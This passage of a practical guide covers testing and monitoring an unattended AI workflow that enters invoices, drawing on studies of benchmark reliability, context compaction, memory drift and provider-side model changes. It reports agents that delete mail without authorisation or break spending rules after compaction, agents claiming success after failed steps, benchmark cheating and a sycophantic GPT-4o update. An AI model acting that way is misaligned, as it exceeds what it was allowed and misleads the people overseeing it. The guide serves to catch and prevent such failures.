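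Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, doesn't remove the variation between runs. The *CFAgentBench* runs used this setting. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero never reduced the spread between runs and sometimes increased it. They attribute the remaining variation to the servers that run the model, for instance rounding in their calculations, and to the agent's environment. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

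The scores *τ-bench* reported in 2024 are long out of date. *XYEval* (2026) reports that five recent models scored 81% to 97% on a single attempt at τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, depending on the model and the type of customer service. Misleading suggestions lowered most of these scores, for example from 86% to 64% for Claude Opus 4.8 on airline tasks. The trial should therefore include cases such as an invoice whose covering email proposes the wrong account code.

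High scores on τ²-bench call for some caution. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that replacing the model that plays the customer raised one agent's retail score from 57% to 81%. Averages also hide variation between repeated runs. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), three older models each attempted 200 selected tasks 50 times. Depending on the model, 47% to 62% of the tasks had both successes and failures, though a single failure in 50 runs is enough to put a task in this group.

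A newer banking test in the same family is harder because the agent must find the relevant rules in about 700 documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best models solved about 25.5% of its tasks on one attempt and that reliability fell sharply over repeated trials. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since listed a top score of 51.3%.

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All the models had low average consistency, and overall reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months.

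An agent can be consistent and still fail most of its tasks. In earlier results for the 26 airline tasks on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, one agent with 32% accuracy had a consistency score of 0.69 because it usually failed the same tasks every time. Another agent, with 79% accuracy, scored only 0.50 for consistency.

The accounting results are much worse. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models eight attempts at each of 160 tasks, including 26 that involved posting transactions, bills and invoices. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly on all eight attempts, and the best model completed 21.5% at least once. But the researchers had selected tasks on which leading models did badly. The average task required seven or eight files, and an answer had to meet all of its roughly 14 grading criteria. These results are a good reason to run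 a new trial before extending an invoice-reading workflow to reconciling accounts, but they don't predict how well it will read one invoice.

### Shadow runs

For the shadow runs, the workflow starts from its normal trigger and processes each invoice as it arrives, but writes its entry to a separate file. The bookkeeper continues to enter every invoice by hand without seeing the workflow's entry. The firm then compares the workflow's entries with the bookkeeper's, which serve as independent right answers that it was already paying for.

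Shadow runs test the trigger and how the workflow handles current suppliers and the real mix of invoices. Three days provide 300 cases, and if none is wrong, the overall error rate is probably no more than 1%. The trial should include the end of a month, even if the firm has to pause it and resume later.

The shadow runs need the same tools and permissions as the later unattended ones. DualEntry, for example, removes from scheduled runs every connector tool that writes or sends, so an instruction to email a report can work in the chat window and fail on the schedule. The shadow runs' output should also be kept separate from live work. OpenAI lets Codex users run scheduled tasks in a separate copy of a project, away from unfinished work, and an invoice workflow can use a test copy of the ledger.

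During shadow runs, the real ledger contains only the bookkeeper's entries, so the workflow never builds on its own earlier mistakes, as it will once it runs unattended.

### Live runs with approval

In the last stage, the workflow proposes an entry, and a person approves, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. This tests how the workflow writes to the ledger, including whether it has the right permissions and whether a retry creates a duplicate entry.

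The reviewer should also check the ledger itself after some approvals. In the study by Li and colleagues, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state in about 10% of failed runs, averaged across models, and sometimes reported success anyway. About 80% of failures happened because the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and some agents carried on as if the step had worked.

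The approval stage gives weaker evidence about accuracy than a shadow run, because the reviewer sees the proposed answer first and may accept a plausible mistake. The reviewer's corrections also keep errors out of the ledger, so this stage can't show how they would build up without a reviewer.

The firm should decide what counts as a pass before each stage begins, because a disappointing result is easy to excuse afterwards. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs and keeping the measures separate. For example, the firm might allow three wrong entries in 300 shadow runs but no duplicate that would lead to a second payment. If the measures were combined into one score, good results on ordinary invoices could hide the duplicates.

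### How large a trial is worth its cost

At 100 invoices a day, the automation will probably save more time than the trial takes. If an entry takes three minutes by hand, the unattended workflow saves five hours a day. Preparing and checking the replay might take six hours, and comparing the results of three days of shadow runs another three. The bookkeeper still makes every entry on those days, which postpones 15 hours of savings. A week of approvals at one minute each takes about eight hours. The total is about 32 hours, which the workflow recovers in about six and a half working days.

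A full trial isn't worth the time for a firm with five invoices a week. Automation would save it 15 minutes a week, so the six hours for the replay alone would take 24 weeks to recover. That firm can test a handful of difficult cases and permanently keep the approval step, which takes five minutes a week.

The size of the trial should also depend on what a mistake costs and whether the firm can undo it. Suppose the firm with 2,000 invoices a month will accept losses of €400 a month. If a wrong account code costs €10 to correct, the firm can tolerate 40 a month, and 149 clean runs are enough. If each wrong entry makes a €400 payment that can't be recovered, the firm can tolerate only one a month, a rate of 0.05%. It would then need 5,990 clean runs, or about three months of checking every invoice. Holding payments for a few days would be cheaper than a trial of that length, provided someone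 inspects them during the delay and can stop a wrong one.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. In their example, an agent that gets nine out of ten tasks right but fails unpredictably can still be useful to someone who reviews its work, though it shouldn't run unattended.

### What to record

The checked runs form the baseline period, the stretch of operation with which the firm will compare later output. An overall error rate is too little to keep, because it won't help anyone work out what has changed. For every run, the firm should store:

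- **The input:** the original file and covering email, the date and the kind of invoice. The kinds show whether a later rise in errors comes from worse performance or from more difficult invoices.
- **The output:** the proposed entry and the entry that finally reached the ledger. Runs that produced nothing belong in the record too.
- **The versions:** the prompt, the model and its settings, the tools, and the lists of suppliers and account codes. Codex users can leave the model on its default setting, in which case the record should name the model that actually ran.
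- **The tool results:** the text that the recognition software extracted and the ledger's replies. Without them, nobody can tell later whether the model misread an amount or received the wrong one.
- **The human verdict:** who checked the entry, whether they saw the workflow's answer first, the right answer, and the type of any error.

The firm should export this record from the automation product before the trial ends. DualEntry's audit trail shows which version of a saved instruction each run used, but deleting a scheduled agent also deletes the conversation that contains its outputs.

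## Failures that come with longer tasks and accumulated context

A trial that processes each invoice in a fresh session gives little evidence about how the workflow will handle a whole day's invoices in one session, or a longer task such as closing the month's accounts. A longer task has more steps that can go wrong. It may also produce more text than the model can read at once, so the software has to shorten the history and can drop instructions when it does.

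### How errors compound

If each step of a task succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. To complete 98% of its 100-step tasks, a workflow could get only about one step in 5,000 wrong.

The formula is meant for steps that depend on one another. If a workflow processes 100 separate invoices a day and gets each right 99% of the time, the chance of a day without mistakes is also 37%, but it gets only one invoice wrong on an average day. If the workflow reconciles an account by carrying a balance through 100 transactions, a single mistake makes the final balance wrong. The formula can also overstate the chance of failure, because an agent may notice and correct its mistakes.

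Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured the decline with nine models and 10,664 attempts at four kinds of artificial task. In one, the model tracked account balances through a series of operations. In another, it followed a hidden chain, using a tool to look up where each link led. A program checked every answer. Mittal compared geometric (r^H), linear and sudden-drop curves, and the geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

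The chain task produced the steepest decline. These are the success rates of five of the nine models:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Qwen2.5-72B would have passed any trial with chains of up to four links. It scored 87% at eight links, which would imply 76% at sixteen if every step were equally reliable, but it scored only 13%. Mittal similarly found that average accuracy per step in long attempts fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Using r^H to extrapolate from a workflow's reliability on short tasks may therefore still overestimate its reliability on long ones.

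The study has several weaknesses. Its models are old by the standards of late 2026, and real work differs from its puzzles. The success rates on the chain task are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B also recovered from 7% to 33%, which doesn't fit any law of decay. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models started at or near a perfect score, but the published figures show seven.

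Mittal's projections for real work also don't follow from the formula, so a firm shouldn't plan with them. With an average r of 0.61, they give 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. But 0.61^8 is 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. Averaging a separate curve for each model could give a slower decline, because the best models would account for most of the successes at long lengths, but Mittal presents the figures as the result of applying the geometric law to the average r.

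Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. METR also estimates an 80% horizon, which the UK AI Security Institute found to be doubling about every 4.2 months.

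An unattended workflow needs a much higher success rate than 50% or 80%. If the chance of failure were constant for every hour, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 98% horizon of 28 minutes. This conversion is rough, and METR's tasks are mostly software work rather than bookkeeping. Still, METR's estimates are a good reason not to expect current models to collapse after sixteen steps as Mittal's did. They also suggest that a model that can do a day's work half the time may be reliable enough to run unattended only on much shorter tasks.

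### How context compaction works

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. This has to hold the instructions, the documents, the results of tool calls and the model's own earlier replies. Context compaction replaces the earlier history with a summary when the text grows too long. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

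1. After each turn, the software that runs the agent compares the length of the history with a limit, typically 90–95% of the context window.
2. When the history reaches the limit, the software asks a model to summarise the work so far.
3. The software discards the old history and starts a new context, which contains the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent carries on from there. If the context fills up again, the next summary draws on the previous summary and whatever has happened since.

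Suppose the firm processes all its invoices in one long session, and the bookkeeper's first message says to leave one supplier's invoices alone until she has settled a dispute. A summary that lists the invoices already entered and those still waiting is enough for the agent to continue, but if it omits the dispute, the agent will enter the supplier's next invoice like any other. This triggers no error message from the model or the ledger. Later summaries can't restore the instruction, because the text they draw on no longer contains it.

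*Slipstream* (2026) gives a similar example from the record of a real coding agent. The agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second file untouched. But the summary contained an instruction to remove a function from everywhere. The agent did so, and the program stopped working.

### Why a good task score can hide the loss

Whether compaction makes an agent worse at its main task depends on what else the agent can consult. In Mittal's comparison, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% for models that saw their full history and by about 50% for models that saw a shortened version. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline rather than the length of the text. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because shortening the history also removed the model's earlier reasoning. It does show that cutting the history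 to save money can hurt performance on longer tasks.

Coding agents are less affected because they keep their work in files and can reread it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 solved 61% of a set of command-line tasks with its history limited to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 59% with its full history. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on long programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each performed about the same at every limit, although GPT-5.4 went through 15 or more compactions per run at the lowest. The score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from about 60% to 38% on one of the three benchmarks when the software compacted its history more often.

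In the same experiments, the summaries also dropped instructions, which the task scores did not reflect. In one benchmark, the opening instructions contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted about one of the three on average, and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. These omissions don't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the context was first summarised.

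Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary lost 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second model that judged the same summaries. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its files what it was building, but the files may not show that a user asked it to leave something alone.

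The invoice workflow has the same weakness. After a compaction, the agent can check the ledger to see which invoices it has entered, but the bookkeeper's request to wait may exist only in the conversation and could be lost.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, described what may be the best-known case of this kind. She had used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then had it work on her much larger real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her mail, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. By her account, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to confirm. Reports differ on how much mail it deleted.

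If her explanation is right, the agent's weeks of success on a small inbox were not evidence of how it would behave after compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent access to an inbox and a tool for deleting mail, asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to delete anything until the user approved. Once the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted mail after compaction in 30 of them.

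The summary lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail without authorisation in 28 of those 75 (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept the instruction (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, 13 sessions still had unauthorised deletions. The sessions combined 20 random starts with five wordings of the request to continue, so they weren't 100 independent tests. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't establish what happened in her inbox.

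### How often summaries lose instructions

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different rules, one at a time, at the start of long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. The methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average. Most of these methods used small or openly available models, or no language model at all. GPT-5.4-mini did better, but kept from 7% to 98% of the rules depending on the setting. In a separate test on 126 rules that people wrote in real software requests, no method kept more than 29%.

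*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured whether agents broke rules they had been given. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, continued with routine work and ended with a request that would break the rule. With the full history, seven models broke no rules in 189 sessions. After the history was compacted into a summary once, they broke the rule in 30% of another 189 sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. A model then judged whether each summary in a larger set had kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the cases where the summary had omitted it and in none where the summary had kept it.

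Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as spending limits, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing private data. Models are trained to follow many general safety rules anyway, while a firm's own policies may exist only in the text it supplies. A firm could therefore see its workflow refuse an obviously dangerous request and wrongly conclude that it still follows the firm's accounting rules.

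Chen also found that how often a model broke the rules depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. In a small test, GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The 30% result came from deliberately short summaries. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%.

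Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 sets of written instructions for AI agents and compacted them with Claude Code's compaction command, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt asked the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but only 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five. The test measured whether the text of the rules survived, and some rules may matter less to an agent's behaviour than others.

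The share of rules that survive one compaction ranges from 17% to 81% across these studies. The 81% comes from real sessions with a commercial coding agent and is probably the best guide for someone using a similar product. Even at that rate, a session with ten rules would have an 88% chance of losing at least one in a single compaction, if losses were independent.

### Memory carried between runs

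Compaction affects the history within a session. A workflow that starts a new session for each invoice avoids building up that history, but errors can still pass from one run to the next through the workflow's stored notes.

Many memory systems periodically merge and rewrite their notes to keep them short. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which this rewriting kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, a bookkeeper might tell the workflow to book one supplier's invoices as repairs until a building project ends. If the rewritten note leaves out the end date, the workflow will keep booking them as repairs after the project ends. Unauthorised actions in the test stopped when each note was stored with a label recording how much authority its source had.

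Keeping every note unchanged can also cause errors. When facts changed, systems that only added notes did worse than systems with no memory, while those that withdrew contradicted notes stayed accurate. So if the accountants renumber the account codes, a workflow with notes from last year may make more mistakes than one that looks up every code each time.

Early runs can't reveal these problems because the memory is still nearly empty. After a month, the firm can copy the memory and process the same test invoices twice, once with the copy and once with an empty memory. If the run with the copy produces more errors, the firm should correct or delete the notes responsible.

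### Claims about drift in systems of several agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) makes much broader claims about systems in which several agents pass work to one another. It reports that drift lowered task success from 87% to 51% and became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. It also reports that tests of fewer than 50 turns catch only 25% of the drift cases that eventually develop.

All these results come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled the behaviour of systems based on GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the simulation's settings determined which answers counted as correct. The numbers therefore describe Rath's model of drift and can't be cited as failure rates of working systems. This is easy to miss because the discussion refers to "our data" from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months. The low p-values show only that the simulated groups differed.

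The article is more useful as a list of things to test. It suggests that agents repeat their own small mistakes when earlier outputs become later inputs, which is plausible for any workflow with a memory. One remedy it proposes is summarising an agent's history periodically, which reduced drift by 52% in the simulation. However, the experiments on real models show that such summaries can also remove the rules an agent is supposed to follow.

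### Starting each run with a fresh context

The simplest remedy for the invoice workflow is to start a new session for each invoice. One invoice and its instructions should fit easily in the context window, so the software doesn't need to compact anything. This recommendation is based mainly on how compaction works. Salle and colleagues list a comparison of fresh contexts and compaction as future work.

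The agent must be able to look up information that is no longer in its context. To catch a duplicate invoice, it can check the ledger instead of relying on the conversation in which it processed the first one. The firm can divide the month-end close into stages, each of which saves its balances and open questions in a file for the next. If that file leaves something out, the next stage will lack it, much as Mittal's models lacked their earlier reasoning when the history was shortened.

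### Keeping and enforcing rules

If a long session is unavoidable, the software can keep the rules separate from the summary. Chen tested a method called constraint pinning, which reinserts the exact text of a rule after every compaction. It reduced violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

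Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and collect the rules in a separate list. The list captured more than 90% of the rules. When the researchers added the list to the summary, the share of test questions answered in line with the rules rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Each question had two possible answers, so 54% was little better than guessing.

A system message, which holds an agent's standing instructions, can serve the same purpose if the software doesn't compact it. Violations didn't increase when Chen put the rule in the system message, but they rose by 50 points when it was in an ordinary user message. The firm should check where its automation product puts a scheduled task's prompt, and whether that text survives compaction.

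The wording of a rule can also affect whether the software keeps it. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested a classifier that picks out safety rules so that the software can keep them unchanged. It recognised every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin." A bookkeeper would therefore do better to write "do not enter invoices from this supplier until I confirm" than "we are in dispute with this supplier." Wang and colleagues found that marking a rule as important and saying that it applied to the whole session raised the share of rules that one method kept, but only from 9% to 24%.

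Even a rule that remains in the text can fail, as the 13 sessions with unauthorised deletions after a reminder show. Permissions are safer than written rules for any action that a program can block. If Yue's agent had only had permission to read mail and write suggestions, it couldn't have deleted anything, whatever its summary contained. The invoice firm can give the workflow permission to create entries but not payments, and have the ledger reject invoices from any supplier on a dispute list. Permissions can't enforce a rule that requires judgement, such as one about when a dinner counts as client entertainment.

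### Checking individual steps

Mittal recommends checks after individual steps because agents rarely recovered from an early error, but didn't test this. By the formula, a task of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable succeeds about 37% of the time. If a check caught nine out of ten errors and let the agent correct them, each step would be 99.9% reliable and the task would succeed about 90% of the time. The gain would be smaller if corrections failed or the check rejected good work.

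These checks need evidence other than the agent's report. After writing an entry, a program can read it back from the ledger and compare it with the intended amount. During a reconciliation, it can confirm after each batch that the opening balance plus the transactions equals the closing balance. The balance check stops an arithmetic error from spreading, though it won't reveal a transaction booked under the wrong account.

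### Testing at full length

A trial should include at least one session as long as the longest that the workflow will run unattended, with the largest inbox or the busiest month end. The firm should record how often compaction occurs and save each summary. If a full-length session would take too long, the firm can lower the compaction limit in some software, as Salle and colleagues did, so that compaction also occurs in a shorter session.

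To test whether rules survive compaction, the bookkeeper can state a harmless rule at the start of a session, such as a ban on entries for an invented supplier, and submit an invoice from that supplier after compaction. If the workflow broke such rules in 30% of sessions, as the agent in the inbox experiment did, there would be a 97% chance of at least one violation in ten independent sessions. The tests should use a copy of the ledger, and the bookkeeper should be able to stop the agent remotely.

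## Changes in the model behind an unchanged workflow

The model can change even when the workflow starts a new session for each invoice to keep out old history. Most firms use a hosted model, which means the workflow sends text to a provider's servers and receives an answer. The provider can change the model, the software around it or the machines it runs on while the firm's prompt stays the same. Answers keep arriving as usual, so the firm probably won't notice if they get worse.

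### How a hosted model can change

A workflow specifies its model by name, and some names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, contrasts the alias "gpt-4o" with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", a dated snapshot. If the firm uses the alias, the model version that processes its invoices may change from one day to the next.

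Providers sometimes redirect exact model names too. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company's public changelog recorded the switch. That record doesn't help if no one checks the changelog while the workflow runs unattended.

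Other changes affect the model's instructions or settings but not the model itself. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code add their own system prompt to the user's text and set defaults, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

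The provider may also run the same model differently. To save memory, it can store the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at lower precision, a technique called quantization. It can move the model to other hardware or route some requests to servers with a different configuration. A bug in the software that runs the model can also change the answers.

Providers also retire old versions. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, puts this at 12 to 18 months after general release. The date depends on the provider, but a workflow that runs for several years will probably have to change models more than once.

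### What pinning a version fixes

A firm can pin a model version by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. The workflow then moves to a new release only when the firm chooses, so the firm can test the release first. Pinning also lets the firm record the exact version used in each run.

Even when the model is pinned, the provider's servers and the text a product adds to the prompt can change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes requests intercepted from command-line AI programs. By default, Anthropic's program added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools to a short question. OpenAI's Codex sent an agent prompt of 21,335 characters. The share of answers in a usable format differed between an earlier set of runs through such a program and the main set of runs, by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.2 points for GPT-5.5.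 The two sets were collected at different times, so part of the gap may come from changes in the model or its servers.

The study recommends calling the provider's API (the interface for other programs) directly and recording every setting, which requires some programming. A firm that schedules its task in a chat product may be able to choose only a model name. It could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, where nothing changes unless the firm changes it, but then it has to maintain the system.

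A pinned version still has a retirement date, and the firm should test the replacement while both versions are available. It can run the same 300 archived invoices through each and compare the results invoice by invoice. If each version gets six wrong, their error rates are equal, but the new version may fail on six that the old one got right. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls such cases "negative flips". If all six come from one large supplier, the firm has a new problem that the overall error rate doesn't show.

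### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the bugs in unusual detail. Pinning the model version would not have prevented any of them.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted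 requests peaked at only 0.18%, so how often the error affected customers depended on where they bought the model.

A change on 25 August introduced another bug, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

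The remaining bug involved numerical precision. Some of the calculations that choose the next token used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different answers for which token was most probable, and the system sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

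Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

A small firm would have had little chance of noticing the routing error from its own results. Anthropic did not publish an error rate for misrouted requests, but suppose the workflow got 6% of misrouted invoices wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to 2.03%. Even if 16% were misrouted, it would be 2.64%, or about two more wrong entries every three days.

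### Product changes in Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products.

| In effect | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
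| 26 March to 10 April | After an hour without activity, the software deleted older reasoning on every turn instead of once | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The API was unaffected, so a firm that called the same models through it, with its own prompt and settings, would have avoided all three problems that a firm running its workflow in Claude Code could have had. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product, which a firm would see only if someone was watching the screen. The deletion bug would probably have affected a workflow that returned to the same conversation every morning, because the session would have been idle all night.

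Anthropic had tested the new line in the system prompt internally for weeks and found no harm. It discovered the 3% drop later, when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of the decline by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her report, though the symptoms match closely. The invoice firm could check its own logs for a similar shift, such as the workflow no longer consulting the list of suppliers before it chooses an account code.

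### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that evaluations of a model update had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company didn't announce the change proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

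This was one of several major updates that OpenAI had made to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. A change in personality could affect bookkeeping, because a more agreeable model might be quicker to accept a wrong account code that a supplier suggests in its email. OpenAI's general tests weren't designed to measure that, so the firm would have to run its own test.

### Complaints without a single cause

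Users can also perceive a decline when the provider finds no large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team after complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. The team found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also found that more sessions were using context compaction, which lowered performance each time it ran, and that users were connecting more tools. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have come from how people used the product.

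Chen, Zaharia and Zou first drew wide attention to model drift by comparing how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each behaved in March and June 2023, though their study is now mainly of historical interest. In one of their tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti and colleagues describe the drop as a change without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the tested versions were explicitly different.

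Critics also objected that the study measured changed behaviour rather than lost ability. The newer version tended to put formatting marks around its code, so even otherwise correct code didn't run as returned. The criticism is fair as a point about GPT-4's ability, but in an unattended workflow a change in format can be as harmful as a loss of ability. If the ledger needs amounts written as "1250.00" and the model starts to write "EUR 1,250", the import may fail or record the wrong amount, even though the model read the invoice correctly.

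### Why the same prompt can give different answers

To detect a change, the firm needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The studies of repeated runs showed that some variation remains even at temperature zero. In 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced much of this variation to how servers group requests.

A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round after each step, that order can affect the result. For example, if the computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

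Inside a language model, these differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may then change. He and his colleagues proposed calculation routines whose results don't depend on batch size. Unless the provider uses something similar, the firm's output depends slightly on how many other customers are active.

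The amount of variation differs between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude models gave the same answer to 97.5% to 98.8% of identical prompts when retested two to four weeks later, while a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. The prompts were moral dilemmas, so the invoice firm has to measure the normal variation in its own workflow during the baseline period. Until then, one changed answer is very weak evidence that the provider has changed anything.

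### Running a probe set

A probe set is a fixed set of inputs with known good answers that the firm reruns on a schedule. The trial has already produced suitable cases. The firm might choose 20 invoices that cover every kind it receives and process each five times every morning. Those 100 daily runs would double its use of the model, so it could run a smaller set daily and the full set once a week.

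The probe runs should use the same product, prompt, model name and tools as the real workflow, but write to a test copy of the ledger. Each run should start from the same copy of any stored memory.

The firm then compares each invoice's success rate with its rate in the baseline period. If the workflow got an invoice right 90% of the time in that period, five daily runs will include at least one failure on 41% of days even if nothing has changed. A later section covers how to set the alarm threshold.

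Invoices whose results vary from run to run can be especially useful for detecting a change in the model. If the model gives the same answer on almost every run, a small change won't affect the result. But if an invoice has come out right in about half of its runs, and ten new runs all give the same result, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce this only about once in 500 times. The probe set should therefore include a few such invoices alongside the ordinary ones.

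In a small manual test, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface, with three to five runs per prompt. Results were mostly stable for tasks involving logins and database queries but varied much more for tasks that required a strict output format. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python in one case, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for each kind of task, and these differences are a good reason to do so.

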